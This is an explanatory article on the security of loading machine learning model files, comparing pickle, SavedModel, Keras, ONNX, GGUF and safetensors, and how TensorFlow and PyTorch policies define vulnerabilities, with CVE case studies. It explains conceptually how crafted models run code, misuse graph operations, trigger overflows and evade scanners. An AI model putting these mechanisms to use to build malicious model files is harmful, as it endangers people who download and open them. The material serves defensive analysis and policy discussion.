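# Whether loading a model file should count as running untrusted code

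## What is in a model file and how loading one can do harm

A trained machine learning model is mostly a very large set of numbers, shared as a file. Few users train their own. Someone who wants to sort photographs or run a chatbot on a laptop downloads a stranger's model from a site such as the Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can upload models, and loads it with one line of code, such as `model = torch.load("model.pt")`. For some kinds of file, running this line is closer to starting a program, though it looks like code that opens an image or a spreadsheet. Loading a malicious file of this kind can delete documents or send passwords to an attacker.

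The engineers who maintain the loading software disagree about which harmful actions by a model file count as flaws in their software. Some regard a model as a program and hold that anyone who opens a stranger's model has agreed to run a stranger's code. Others promise that loading is safe, or write their software on the assumption that the file may be hostile. This disagreement affects whether anyone fixes a reported problem and how careful people need to be when they download models.

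### What the file holds

Every model file holds weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The runtime, the software that opens the file and computes the model's outputs, also needs the model's structure, meaning which calculations to do with the weights and in what order. Some formats store the structure with the weights as a computation graph, a list of operations in the order the runtime performs them. In other formats, the file only names a known design, and the runtime has its own code for that design. Files may also hold settings, such as the longest text the model can take in, and a few formats can hold program code.

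*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides model file formats into code-based ones, which save a model's program objects directly, and data-based ones, which describe the model in a notation such as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The two categories can overlap, since a .keras file is mostly JSON but can still contain Python code.

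| Format | Mostly used with | What it holds | Main way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle checkpoint (.pt, .pth, .pkl) | PyTorch, scikit-learn | Weights and other Python objects, as instructions for rebuilding them | Code runs during loading |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow | A folder with a computation graph, weights and optional extra files | Permitted operations reach files or the network |
| .keras | Keras | A ZIP archive with a JSON description, weights and sometimes Python code | Embedded code runs during loading |
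| ONNX | ONNX Runtime and others | A computation graph of predefined operations, with weights | A bug in the runtime |
| GGUF | llama.cpp | Weights, settings and vocabulary | A bug in the runtime |
| safetensors | PyTorch and other frameworks | Weights and a short header | A bug in the software that reads it |

PyTorch and TensorFlow are general toolkits for building and running models. Keras is a simpler interface for the same work, closely tied to TensorFlow. llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, and ONNX is designed to move models between toolkits.

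A crafted model, a file built to make the software misbehave, can do harm in three ways: it can contain code that the format runs by design, use permitted operations that reach outside the model, or trigger bugs in the software that reads the data.

### Code that runs by design

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Reading a pickle file rebuilds those objects in memory from the file's bytes, a process called deserialization. The file is in effect a list of instructions that the reader carries out in order: make a list, put this number in it, fetch this class, build an object from it with these arguments. The file stores classes and functions only by name, without their code, according to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module. To get a class or function, the reader imports the named module and takes it from there.

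A normal file names the classes that hold tables of weights, but an attacker can craft one that names a function for running system commands and supplies the command as an argument. Python already includes such a function, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a program. This allows arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any command with the rights of the user who opened the file, even while the file is still loading.

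None of this requires a bug. Python's developers warn at the top of the pickle documentation, "Only unpickle data you trust", and point people with untrusted data to plainer formats such as JSON, where reading a file does not in itself let an attacker run code.

Keras allows the same thing more directly. Its Lambda layers let a developer put any Python expression into a network, and saving the model can store the compiled expression in the file. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes adding such a layer to an existing model in HDF5, the older Keras format. Loading the file was enough to run the code. HiddenLayer also found a file named exploit.h5 that someone had uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal on Christmas Day 2022. Its code only printed the word "INFECTED", and HiddenLayer thought it was a test of antivirus products. Digregorio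 and colleagues cite measurements showing 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

### Permitted operations that reach outside the model

A computation graph can use only operations the runtime already has code for, which makes it look much safer than a pickle file. A typical graph takes an image, multiplies it by a table of weights, sets the negative results to zero and repeats this with the next table. The file's author can arrange the operations in any order but cannot add new ones. The protection this gives depends on which operations the runtime supports, and TensorFlow supports many, including reading files, writing files and searching folders.

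HiddenLayer tested what an attacker could build from these. A SavedModel does not store Python functions, so the researchers could use only TensorFlow's own operations. One of their models opened a text file on the disk and returned the contents as its output. Many services return only a label such as "cat", so the researchers also built an image model that leaked a file piece by piece in response to particular pictures. Another model wrote a file of their choosing. An attacker could easily turn this into arbitrary code execution, since a model that can write files can overwrite a script that another program later runs.

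The TensorFlow policy of the time, which HiddenLayer quoted, also listed network traffic and new processes among the possible effects of executing a graph. A later academic paper, *My model is malware to you* (2025), presents a systematic analysis of TensorFlow's functions and an attack, TensorAbuse, that exploits them. Here too, each operation works as documented, and the harm comes from combining them.

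ONNX files also contain graphs, but they carry less risk because their operations come from a limited, predefined set meant for machine learning. Digregorio and colleagues judge arbitrary code execution through these files unlikely, though they note that external libraries can extend the set. The risk here depends more on which operations a graph can use than on whether the file contains a graph.

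### Data only, and a bug in the reader

A data-only format stores numbers and settings and has no place for instructions. The plainest example is safetensors. According to Hugging Face, the company behind it, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header comes next, as JSON text, and the rest of the file is raw numbers.

GGUF holds more. According to the specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, a file contains, in order: a header with counts, the settings as pairs of names and values, a short entry for each table of weights, and the weights themselves. Each entry gives the table's name, dimensions (at most four), number type and position in the file. The specification lists a computation graph only as a future extension. The chat template, a setting that determines how a conversation is turned into input for the model, fits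 the label "data-only" less well. It is written in Jinja, a small templating language, so a program has to interpret it, whereas it would only copy a number.

When a model file contains nothing to execute, an attacker has to look for mistakes in the software that reads it. The most important is memory corruption, where the program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside. This often starts when the program does arithmetic on numbers the attacker chose.

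Take an invented runtime that keeps sizes in a counter with room for values from 0 to 65,535. Past the highest value the counter starts again from 0, like the odometer of an old car. The header of a crafted model gives one table of weights, with 260 rows and 256 columns, at one byte per weight. The runtime multiplies:

- true size: 260 × 256 = 66,560 bytes
- size in the counter: 66,560 − 65,536 = 1,024 bytes

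The runtime reserves 1,024 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and copies 260 rows of weights into it one at a time. The first four rows fill the buffer. The remaining 256 rows, 65,536 bytes in all, overwrite whatever the program was keeping in the memory after it.

The program usually crashes. But the attacker chose those bytes, and if they overwrite data the program uses to decide which code to run next, the attacker may be able to take control. Getting from a crash to control usually takes considerable extra work, and operating systems have defences that make it harder, so people can disagree about how serious the same bug is. The fix is simple. The program should check that the product fits in the counter before using it, and refuse the file if it does not.

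Real runtimes mostly use 64-bit counters, which start again from zero only after about 18 exabytes, or 18 billion gigabytes. A GGUF file can still exceed that limit, because its dimensions are also 64-bit numbers and it can state the dimensions of an enormous table without containing one. A public record from March 2026, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), described this bug in llama.cpp. Given certain dimensions, the software computed a size of, for example, 4 megabytes when the true size was in the exabytes. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers a related bug from the same month, in which llama.cpp reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. The developers had already repaired a similar bug in the same source file but had missed some places.

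PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says that loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". This is a fair claim about the format, since the file contains nothing to run, but whether it holds for a particular program that reads the format depends on how carefully somebody wrote that program. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore commissioned an outside audit. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, though they did find some imprecision in the specification. That is good evidence about the code they examined, but weaker evidence about other programs that may open such files.

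A user with a weights-only file also has to get the model's structure from somewhere. Digregorio and colleagues point out that if the structure comes as a Python script from the same stranger, the danger has only moved from the model file to the script.

### Loading, running and bad answers

Loading a model means reading the file and building the model in memory, while running it means giving it an input and computing an output. People often do both within a second and see no difference, but an attack may need only one of them. Pickle code and Keras Lambda code can run at loading, so even a person who opens the file just to look at the model's structure is exposed. HiddenLayer's graphs, by contrast, read files when someone ran the model. Parsing bugs can occur at either stage. Of the two llama.cpp bugs above, CVE-2026-27940 is in the function that first reads the file, while the overflow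 in CVE-2026-33298 comes later, when the program processes the table of weights.

Somebody can train a model to give harmful answers, such as misreading certain road signs or recommending insecure code, and store it in the safest file format available. The model then runs normally and does not damage the computer, so checking the file format would not help. This kind of sabotage is a serious problem, but the dispute over loading is about attacks on the computer that opens the file.

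A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, gives some protection against all three routes. The llama.cpp documentation gives containers and virtual machines as examples. Code that escapes from the model can then reach little, provided the user has kept little else in the sandbox. HiddenLayer objects that people often don't do this, and that if the sandbox contains training data, the code can still steal or tamper with it.

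### What counts as a vulnerability

Many software projects publish a security policy, usually in a file called SECURITY.md, in which the maintainers define what counts as a vulnerability and explain how to report one. In practice, the policy separates the uses of the software that the maintainers take responsibility for from those they don't. TensorFlow's policy explicitly limits vulnerabilities to problems that occur in uses it describes as safe. The same crash, caused by the same sort of file, can therefore be a vulnerability in one project and an ordinary bug in another.

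A security boundary is a line the maintainers promise an attacker cannot cross, so crossing it counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's criteria for repairing Windows describe it as a separation between code and data that have different levels of trust. Microsoft's standard example is the separation between the core of the operating system and the ordinary programs that run on top. The software engineer Mark Russinovich, as cited on the Shostack + Friends blog, defines it as a wall that code and data can pass through only if a security policy authorises it. A filter that stops most attacks may be well worth having, but it is a security boundary only if somebody has promised that it will hold.

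Once found, a vulnerability can get a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The number lets people be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many CNAs make the software in question; others are researchers, companies that run bug bounties, or national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly by the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy", and the word "implicit" leaves a lot of room for argument.

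The CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In the current versions of the standard, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything from 9.0 is "critical". The llama.cpp bug CVE-2026-27940 scores 7.8, according to *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page cautions that CVSS measures severity, not risk. An administrator can use the score to judge how bad a successful attack would be, but it gives little indication of whether anyone will try one.

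In its advisory *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), the CERT Coordination Center doubted that all newcomers to the field understand the risk. It wrote that a user may assume a model opened with a trusted library will run only that library's code and do nothing but compute a prediction. A maintainer can reply that the documentation told the user otherwise, and the user can answer that software which reads files ought to survive a bad one. Projects disagree about whether the fault lies in the runtime or in the decision to open the file when a crafted model harms the user.

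## TensorFlow: a model is a program

TensorFlow's maintainers say in their current security policy that using an untrusted model or graph is "equivalent to running untrusted code", because the runtime carries out the operations in a computation graph much as Python carries out the lines of a script. They therefore blame the decision to open an untrusted file, and they recommend a sandbox for anyone who still wants to run one.

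### What the policy counts as a vulnerability

TensorFlow's maintainers do not describe running untrusted models or checkpoints as safe, so a flaw that harms only people who do this counts as an ordinary bug.

TensorFlow counts memory corruption in an operation as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it "through production-grade, benign models". The attack therefore has to come from something other than the model, usually its input.

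The instructions for reporting such a bug are narrower. The maintainers ask for a working exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub, a model-sharing site that moved to Kaggle in 2023, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Suppose a bank discovers that a customer can corrupt memory through the bank's own fraud detector. The bug seems to pass the written test, but the bank can't demonstrate it as asked unless one of Alphabet's models uses the same operation in the same way. The wording is "please demonstrate", and the policy doesn't specify what happens to a report without such a demonstration.

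Several people's models often share one server. If one model brings the whole server down, the maintainers don't count this as a vulnerability, because a model can exhaust a machine in many ways and the operator can limit requests or restart the server. A single `tile` operation, which repeats a table, can exhaust a server's memory. Repeating a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers 1,000 times in each direction produces a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The operator is also responsible for keeping one customer's model away from another customer's data.

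The same premise explains a warning about `tf.train.Server`, which spreads a computation over several machines. The server runs graphs from anyone who can connect, without checking them. Since a graph is a program, anyone on the network can run arbitrary code on the server, so the maintainers intend it for internal networks only.

A TensorFlow checkpoint, which stores weights without a graph, carries a smaller risk. The user has to define the model first, so the stranger supplies only values, and the harm these values can do depends on the surrounding code. For example, the maintainers describe a program that builds a file path from text stored in the checkpoint, which lets whoever made the checkpoint choose the file. An older version of TensorFlow's policy describes a graph in which a stored value decides whether a harmless or an unsafe branch runs. Neither example applies to an ordinary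 image classifier that only multiplies by its weights. But the maintainers still discourage using untrusted checkpoints, so a bug in the code that reads them would not count as a vulnerability if only a crafted checkpoint could trigger it.

The maintainers consider it safe to give TensorFlow untrusted data in eight formats, including PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV sound and CSV tables. They chose these formats based on the security history of the libraries that read them. The list includes no video formats. It also omits JPEG, which is surprising because people use TensorFlow to sort photographs, and cameras usually save those as JPEGs.

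### What a graph can reach

TensorFlow's ReadFile and WriteFile operations have legitimate uses, since a model may need to read a list of labels or save its results without any surrounding Python code.

A scanner can easily search for names like these. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, looked for less obvious operations in TensorFlow 2.18.0. They had an agent built on a language model go through the source code and pick out functions that remain in the file when someone saves a model. The agent then checked whether these could read files, write files, or send or receive data over a network. The researchers verified a sample of the results by hand:

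| Operation | Ordinary purpose | What it lets a graph do |
|---|---|---|
| FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | Turning a file into a dataset | Read a file |
| InitializeTableFromTextFile | Filling a lookup table | Read a file |
| SaveSlices | Saving tables of numbers | Write a file |
| PrintV2 | Printing messages | Add text to a file |
| DebugIdentity | Debugging | Send data to another computer |
| rpc_client, rpc_call | Calling a program on another computer | Receive and send data |

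The earlier TensorAbuse study, *My model is malware to you*, went further. Ruofan Zhu and colleagues developed one technique to find functions that survive saving, which they call persistent, and another that uses language models to classify what each function can do. They found 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, with five main capabilities. They used 20 of the functions to make five building blocks, which they then used to make four attacks.

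*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes the four in more detail. One plants a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so the attacker's code runs when another program imports that library. Another sends a private file to the attacker's server. A third reveals the victim's network address, and the fourth lets the attacker log in to the victim's machine. All four start when someone runs the model, not when they load it.

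Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks on Hugging Face's scanner, TensorFlow Hub's scanner and ModelScan, a separate scanning tool. None detected any of the attacks. The researchers reported this to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, so the scanners may have improved since. The study strongly supports the maintainers' premise, because none of the attacks needs a memory bug.

### One overflow, two answers

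A hypothetical operation that copies a picture into a buffer illustrates the benign-models test. The graph sets the buffer's size, and the operation's programmer forgot to check that the picture fits.

A trusted classifier reserves a buffer of 150,528 bytes, enough for 224 × 224 pixels at three bytes each, and first shrinks every picture to that size, so nothing can overflow. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to write a different graph, for example one that reserves 1,000 bytes and then copies in the same picture. The other 149,528 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Under the current policy this is not a vulnerability, because the victim has to run the attacker's graph, and that graph could more easily have overwritten a file.

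Now take a second trusted model with the same buffer. Its publisher left out the shrinking step, because the publisher's app only ever sends pictures of the right size. An attacker ignores the app and sends the server a PNG of 300 × 300 pixels:

- decoded picture: 300 × 300 × 3 = 270,000 bytes
- overflow: 270,000 − 150,528 = 119,472 bytes

The attacker chose those bytes by choosing the colour of every pixel. The same line of code is at fault, but here the graph is not malicious, PNG is on the list of safe formats, and the attacker had no prior access to the server. The bug passes the test if the attacker can use the overflow to take control of the program. It would fail again if the flaw were in the JPEG decoder and only a JPEG could trigger it, because the maintainers advise a sandbox for that format.

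TensorFlow has also had bugs that hostile inputs could trigger. Its list of security advisories includes a 2022 memory error in decoding PNG images and a 2023 crash on GIFs with several frames. stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, a page that collects CVEs, lists a May 2025 bug in TensorFlow Serving, the software for running models on a server. Malformed JSON input could crash the server, and the CVE has a score of 7.5.

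It is hard to know in advance which bugs honest models expose, because nobody can inspect them all. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that finds memory bugs by fuzzing the C++ code behind each operation, which means feeding it large numbers of odd values until something breaks. When that code crashes, the tool writes a short Python program that causes the same crash through TensorFlow's public functions. The tool helped developers find and fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, 39 of which got CVEs.

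Such a Python program proves that the bug exists, but not that an attacker gains anything from it, since someone who can already run Python on a machine has little need for a memory bug. Christou and colleagues answer that applications pass their users' data to these operations. They cite Watson Discovery, an IBM service built on TensorFlow, because IBM has said that an attacker could exploit some TensorFlow bugs with a specially crafted request. They did not build a complete attack of this kind.

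This argument works well for operations that handle data from users, but it is much weaker where the invalid value is a setting in the graph. For example, a 2021 advisory covers a crash in `max_pool3d`, an operation that summarises small blocks of data, when the block size is zero or negative. The model's author normally sets that size, so a user who uploads a picture can't change it.

### How the policy changed

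By November 2019, TensorFlow's policy already included the rule "Always execute untrusted models inside a sandbox".

The TensorFlow policy's older wording defined a vulnerability very differently, as an operation doing something outside its specification. A file-writing operation that wrote a file was behaving correctly, even in a malicious graph, but a matrix multiplication that let someone run code was a vulnerability. Bugs that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or exit uncleanly were generally vulnerabilities too. There was no exception for crafted graphs, so the first overflow above would have counted.

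The maintainers applied this rule in practice. Their advisories include data corruption caused by an invalid model file in 2020 and a crash caused by a graph function that calls itself in 2022. The numbers rose steeply:

| Year | Advisories on TensorFlow's list |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 34 |
| 2021 | 200 |
| 2022 | 170 |
| 2023 | 20 |

These are advisories, not CVEs. In most, a bad argument makes an operation crash or access the wrong memory, but a few concern other things, such as a command-line tool that could run injected code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a memory bug, fixed in version 2.12.0, that could lead to "a crash or remote code execution".

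Counts of CVEs are similar. Christou and colleagues report more than 280 for memory safety alone in 2021 and 2022. *MegaVul* (2024), a dataset of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, gives an average of 130 a year since 2021, the same as the average of the last three rows above. The yearly number fell after 2021, although *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes exponential growth, from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. The last two figures look like running totals, since the advisories from 2018 to 2021 also add up to 243.

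The peak probably reflects the search for bugs more than the quality of the code. A few teams, including ones at the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Baidu, reported a large share of the bugs, and a working fuzzing tool can find dozens of similar ones.

Since then, new entries have become rare. The catalogue *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* holds 403 CVEs, but only three date from between April 2024 and February 2026, and one of those is for Keras. People still report the old kind of bug. In April 2024 someone reported a crash in `max_pool3d` when the block size is too large to huntr, a site that pays for reports of security flaws. The crash closely resembles the bug that got an advisory in 2021, but huntr lists the report as "informative", with no CVE. A crash in `split_v`, an operation that cuts a table into pieces, had the same outcome in February 2024, and it also had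 a counterpart in the 2021 advisories.

The maintainers seem to have rewritten the policy around this time. *On malicious models* (5stars217, 2023) still paraphrased the older wording on 30 March 2023, and the CERT Coordination Center quoted the newer sentence about untrusted code in April 2024. The maintainers may have added the sentence about benign models in the same rewrite or later, so it is unclear how much of the fall in advisories it explains.

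The older policy held that a model is a program and that a memory bug reachable only through a crafted model is still a vulnerability, two ideas that now seem to conflict. To exclude such bugs, the maintainers must also argue that an attacker gains nothing from them. This is true when the victim runs any graph with every operation available, but not when the victim has blocked the operations that access files and the network, because a memory bug in one of the remaining operations could then be the attacker's only way around the restriction.

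### Whether a filter could make a SavedModel safe

Many users think of a SavedModel as data or, as 5stars217 observes, at most as a pure function, which turns an input into an output and touches nothing else. Even specialists were once unsure how to treat hostile models. The slides for the 2021 Black Hat talk *AIModel Mutator Finding Vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* mark malicious models as an "open question".

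The CERT Coordination Center wants developers of such software to bring their policies and code closer to what users assume. In a case about Keras, Google held that the documentation covered the matter well enough. The users' mistake is a good reason to show a warning when a model is loaded, instead of in a policy file that few users open. But TensorFlow may not be able to give users what they expect. The maintainers write that there are currently "no good ways to detect malicious models", and they recommend a sandbox instead.

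The scanners' failure in the TensorAbuse study supports them. Nabeel and Starov explain that scanners look for the names of functions already known to be dangerous, so they miss a debugging operation that can also send data. They propose using a language model to check files that pass the first scan. RE-MOAT, the detector in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, instead monitors what a model does while it runs, and it caught all four TensorAbuse attacks. However, four published attacks are a small test, and this kind of detector detects an attack only once the malicious model is running.

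A filter could instead list the operations it permits. An ordinary image model needs no operation that touches a file, so the software could accept only graphs built from a set of purely mathematical operations. ONNX restricts its models in roughly this way. In the older TensorFlow policy, the maintainers called the idea "possible in theory" but still recommended a sandbox. Such a filter would reject some legitimate models that use unusual operations. It could make the format safe, but only if the permitted operations had no exploitable memory bugs, which is a lot to assume after 370 advisories in two years. Under the current policy, the maintainers may not treat those bugs as vulnerabilities.

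Some smaller protections would be easy to add. *TensorFlow SavedModel Asset Path Resolution (Policy-Sensitive Hardening Report)* (2026) describes one for the extra files that a SavedModel can include, such as a vocabulary. When TensorFlow 2.21.0 loads the model, it doesn't check that the names of these files stay inside the model's folder. A crafted model can therefore name a private file elsewhere on the disk, and an application that opens the supposed vocabulary reads the private file instead. The report recommends rejecting such names. It notes that the maintainers may consider the problem out of scope, so it suggests presenting the fix as extra protection rather than as a vulnerability fix. The check wouldn't stop a malicious graph from reading the same file with an ordinary operation, but it would help an application that loads a model and opens its vocabulary without running the graph.

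## PyTorch: a model is a program, but one loading mode is meant to be safe

Like TensorFlow's maintainers, PyTorch's treat models as programs. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of version 2.6, describes running an untrusted model as "equivalent to running untrusted code" and also recommends a sandbox. But PyTorch users often already have the model's structure and need only the weights from a stranger, and the maintainers offer a filter for that case.

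The maintainers rank safetensors first because it "gives the most safety", although it supports the least. They rank `torch.load`, the function that opens pickle files, second, provided the user sets `weights_only=True`. They call this "secure to our knowledge" but concede that it has a "significantly larger surface of attack". Loading an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`, they write, "MUST never be done". The PyTorch Foundation now lists safetensors among its projects, on the site where Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026) reports on their progress. PyTorch users still produce pickle files because `torch.save` writes them by default.

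The policy is unclear about whether a flaw in the restricted mode counts as a vulnerability. All of this advice appears under the heading "Using Pytorch Securely", and the maintainers write that none of the topics under that heading count as vulnerabilities. Read literally, this excludes even a flaw in the mode they call secure, but they have not applied it that way.

### How the restricted mode works

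A .pt file is normally a ZIP archive that contains a file of pickle instructions and a folder holding the weights as raw numbers. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* recommends saving only a state dict, a dictionary that pairs a name with each table of weights, which PyTorch calls a tensor. In one example on the page, a network with two small layers has a state dict of four tensors, with 13 numbers in all. To rebuild that state dict, a program makes a dictionary, builds the four tensors and stores each under its name. None of these steps needs a function that runs commands or opens network connections, so a program that loads only weights can do without nearly all of Python.

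The restricted mode has its own pickle reader, which the developers based on Python's, according to a comment in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. It carries out a file's instructions in order, as Python's does, but never imports anything. When an instruction names a class or function, the reader checks the name against a list of permitted ones and stops with an error if it isn't there. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the PyTorch change that introduced the mode, permitted numbers, text, true-or-false values, lists, tuples and dictionaries, plus a few of PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage.

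| Instruction in the file | Ordinary pickle reader | Restricted reader |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty dictionary | Makes it | Makes it |
| Fetch the class for an ordered dictionary | Imports it | Finds it on the list |
| Fetch a tensor class that a user wrote | Imports it | Stops, unless the user has added the class to the list |
| Fetch a function that runs system commands | Imports it | Stops |

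The usual pickle attack depends on the instruction in the last row. In restricted mode, loading stops when it reaches that instruction, so the attacker's command never runs.

### The new default and what it broke

The restricted mode was originally off by default. In November 2024 the maintainer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the default was changing in the test versions, and version 2.6 extended the change to everyone. Since then, `torch.load` has used the restricted mode unless the caller switches it off or supplies a different pickle module.

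Plain state dicts load as before. A file that holds a whole saved model object now fails to load, so `model = torch.load("model.pt")`, common in older scripts, may stop with an error. Files with NumPy arrays or unusual kinds of tensor fail too, until the user adds the missing classes to the list.

The error message gives two workarounds, both only for people who trust the source. One is to set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution. The other is to add the missing class or function to the list. Changing the setting takes a few seconds and is the same every time, whereas adding to the list requires the user to read someone's code and judge whether it is safe with any values a stranger might supply. A careless addition weakens the filter because a file can then call the added function during loading. A helper function lists the names in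 a checkpoint that are not yet permitted, but it reads the file without running it, so it can miss types that appear only during loading.

The documentation recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, but the policy forbids that setting for untrusted files. Someone who gets such a checkpoint from a stranger therefore has no approved way to open it directly. They can ask the author for a state dict, or use a sandbox to open the file and save only its weights, then load the new file in restricted mode.

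Administrators can also set the mode from outside a program, which helps when they can't edit its code. One environment variable forces `weights_only=True` on every call, even those that set it to `False`. A second variable turns the restriction off, but only for calls that don't specify a mode.

### Two holes in the restricted mode

A security researcher, Ji'an Zhou, found that a crafted model could run commands even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. Zhou's report, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, begins by noting that PyTorch's documentation treats this mode as safe. Zhou wrote that because everyone knows `weights_only=False` is unsafe, people use `weights_only=True` to protect themselves. PyTorch's maintainers accepted this argument, and the flaw became CVE-2025-32434. The same argument would not persuade TensorFlow's maintainers,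 who have made no such promise about strangers' files.

The fix seems to stop `torch.load`, in restricted mode, from passing a file to the loader for TorchScript, another PyTorch format, which stores a model's program along with its weights. If so, the list of permitted types was sound, but PyTorch never checked it for files passed to that loader.

Version 2.6.0, which made the restricted mode the default, also fixed this vulnerability, and it came out before the CVE. Users on version 2.5.1 or earlier who had set `weights_only=True` themselves had the best reason to complain, because they had followed the advice and were still exposed.

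Zhou also reported the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which is in the restricted reader itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives two causes. One is that the reader applied an instruction for storing a value in a dictionary to objects that were not dictionaries. Python uses the same notation to store a value under a dictionary key and to write a number into a table, so the instruction's effect depends on the object.

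The other is a mismatch of sizes. The pickle instructions state how many numbers a tensor has, while the numbers themselves are in a separate file in the archive. Suppose the instructions state 1,000,000 numbers of four bytes each, but the file holds only 1,000:

- stated size: 1,000,000 × 4 = 4,000,000 bytes
- actual size: 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bytes

A program that relies on the stated size treats 3,996,000 bytes of other memory as part of the tensor. Such a file can contain only names on the permitted list, because the fault is in how the reader handles what the list permits.

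| | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 April 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Possible harm | Arbitrary code execution | Memory corruption, potentially arbitrary code execution |
| Affected versions | 2.5.1 and earlier | All before 2.10.0 |
| First repaired version | 2.6.0 | 2.10.0 |
| CVSS score | 9.3 (version 4.0) | 8.8 (version 3.1) |

The scores come from different versions of the standard. The score in OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) is also based on the assumption that the victim doesn't have to do anything, while the later score reflects that somebody has to open the file.

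The developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, take the second flaw less seriously. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* labels it a "Minor issue", and the stable release still ships PyTorch 2.6.0 without the fix. Users who install PyTorch from that release get the safe default and the fix for the first flaw, but not for the second.

PyTorch's maintainers document that a model file loaded with `weights_only=False` can run commands, and they don't treat this as a vulnerability. Whether the same harm counts as a critical flaw in PyTorch or as the user's mistake therefore depends on that one argument.

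### A more cautious promise

By the time of the second CVE, the maintainers had qualified their claims about the mode. On 27 October 2025 Mikayla Gawarecki, who had announced the new default, made a change titled "Document limitations of weights_only in SECURITY.md and torch.load doc", according to the history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The current version of that page says the restricted mode narrows the opportunities for attack. The mode does not protect against denial of service, such as a file that crashes the program or uses up its memory. The developers write that they try to prevent memory corruption but that it "might still be possible".

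They also warn that a file may load correctly and cause problems later. Their example is a sparse tensor, which stores only some of a table's entries, each with its position. Suppose a program loads two ordinary tensors, one with values and one with positions, and combines them into a sparse tensor with room for 1,000 entries. If the file gives position 5,000 and the program doesn't check it, the program may read or write outside the table. According to PyTorch's *torch.load*, by version 2.14 the restricted mode always checks the positions when the file itself contains a sparse tensor. A program that builds one after loading must still check the positions itself.

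So far, the maintainers have not used this caution as an excuse to reject reports of memory corruption. Debian's entry links CVE-2026-24747 to PyTorch issue 163105, and Gawarecki's change is number 165645. GitHub numbers a project's issues and changes in one sequence, so someone had filed that issue before the maintainers wrote down the limits. The maintainers probably knew of a memory problem when they wrote that one might exist, and they still fixed it and published it as a vulnerability.

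The advice to users has become stricter. The *torch.load* page for version 2.14 warns "Never load data from an untrusted source", although the restricted mode is now the default. Taken literally, this rules out loading untrusted files even in the restricted mode, which is the main reason for having it. The maintainers treat flaws in the mode as vulnerabilities but advise people not to depend on it. That is a reasonable way to run a second line of defence, but it is confusing for a user who wants to know whether to open a file.

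### Loaders without the same protection

PyTorch can also export a model as a program, with its computation graph and weights together in a .pt2 file, so the user doesn't need separate Python code for the structure. But `torch.export.load`, which opens these files, had no setting to enforce restricted loading in version 2.10.0, according to a March 2026 report in the vulnerability database VulDB, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*.

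The report describes two ways a .pt2 file can reach the unrestricted pickle reader. The file's own settings can select it, so whoever made the file can choose the reader. PyTorch can also fall back to unrestricted pickle after an error during loading. This fallback undoes the protection of the restricted reader, which is supposed to stop a malicious file with an error.

VulDB assigned this flaw the number CVE-2026-4538 without a request from PyTorch's maintainers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) scores it 7.8 and notes that the project learned of the problem through a proposed code change but "has not reacted yet". OSV's *CVE-2026-4538*, a record of the same flaw, scores it 1.9. Both scores are based on an attacker who already has some access to the machine, whereas the scores for the two `torch.load` flaws are based on an attack over a network. Yet in all these cases the victim may simply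 have downloaded and opened a file.

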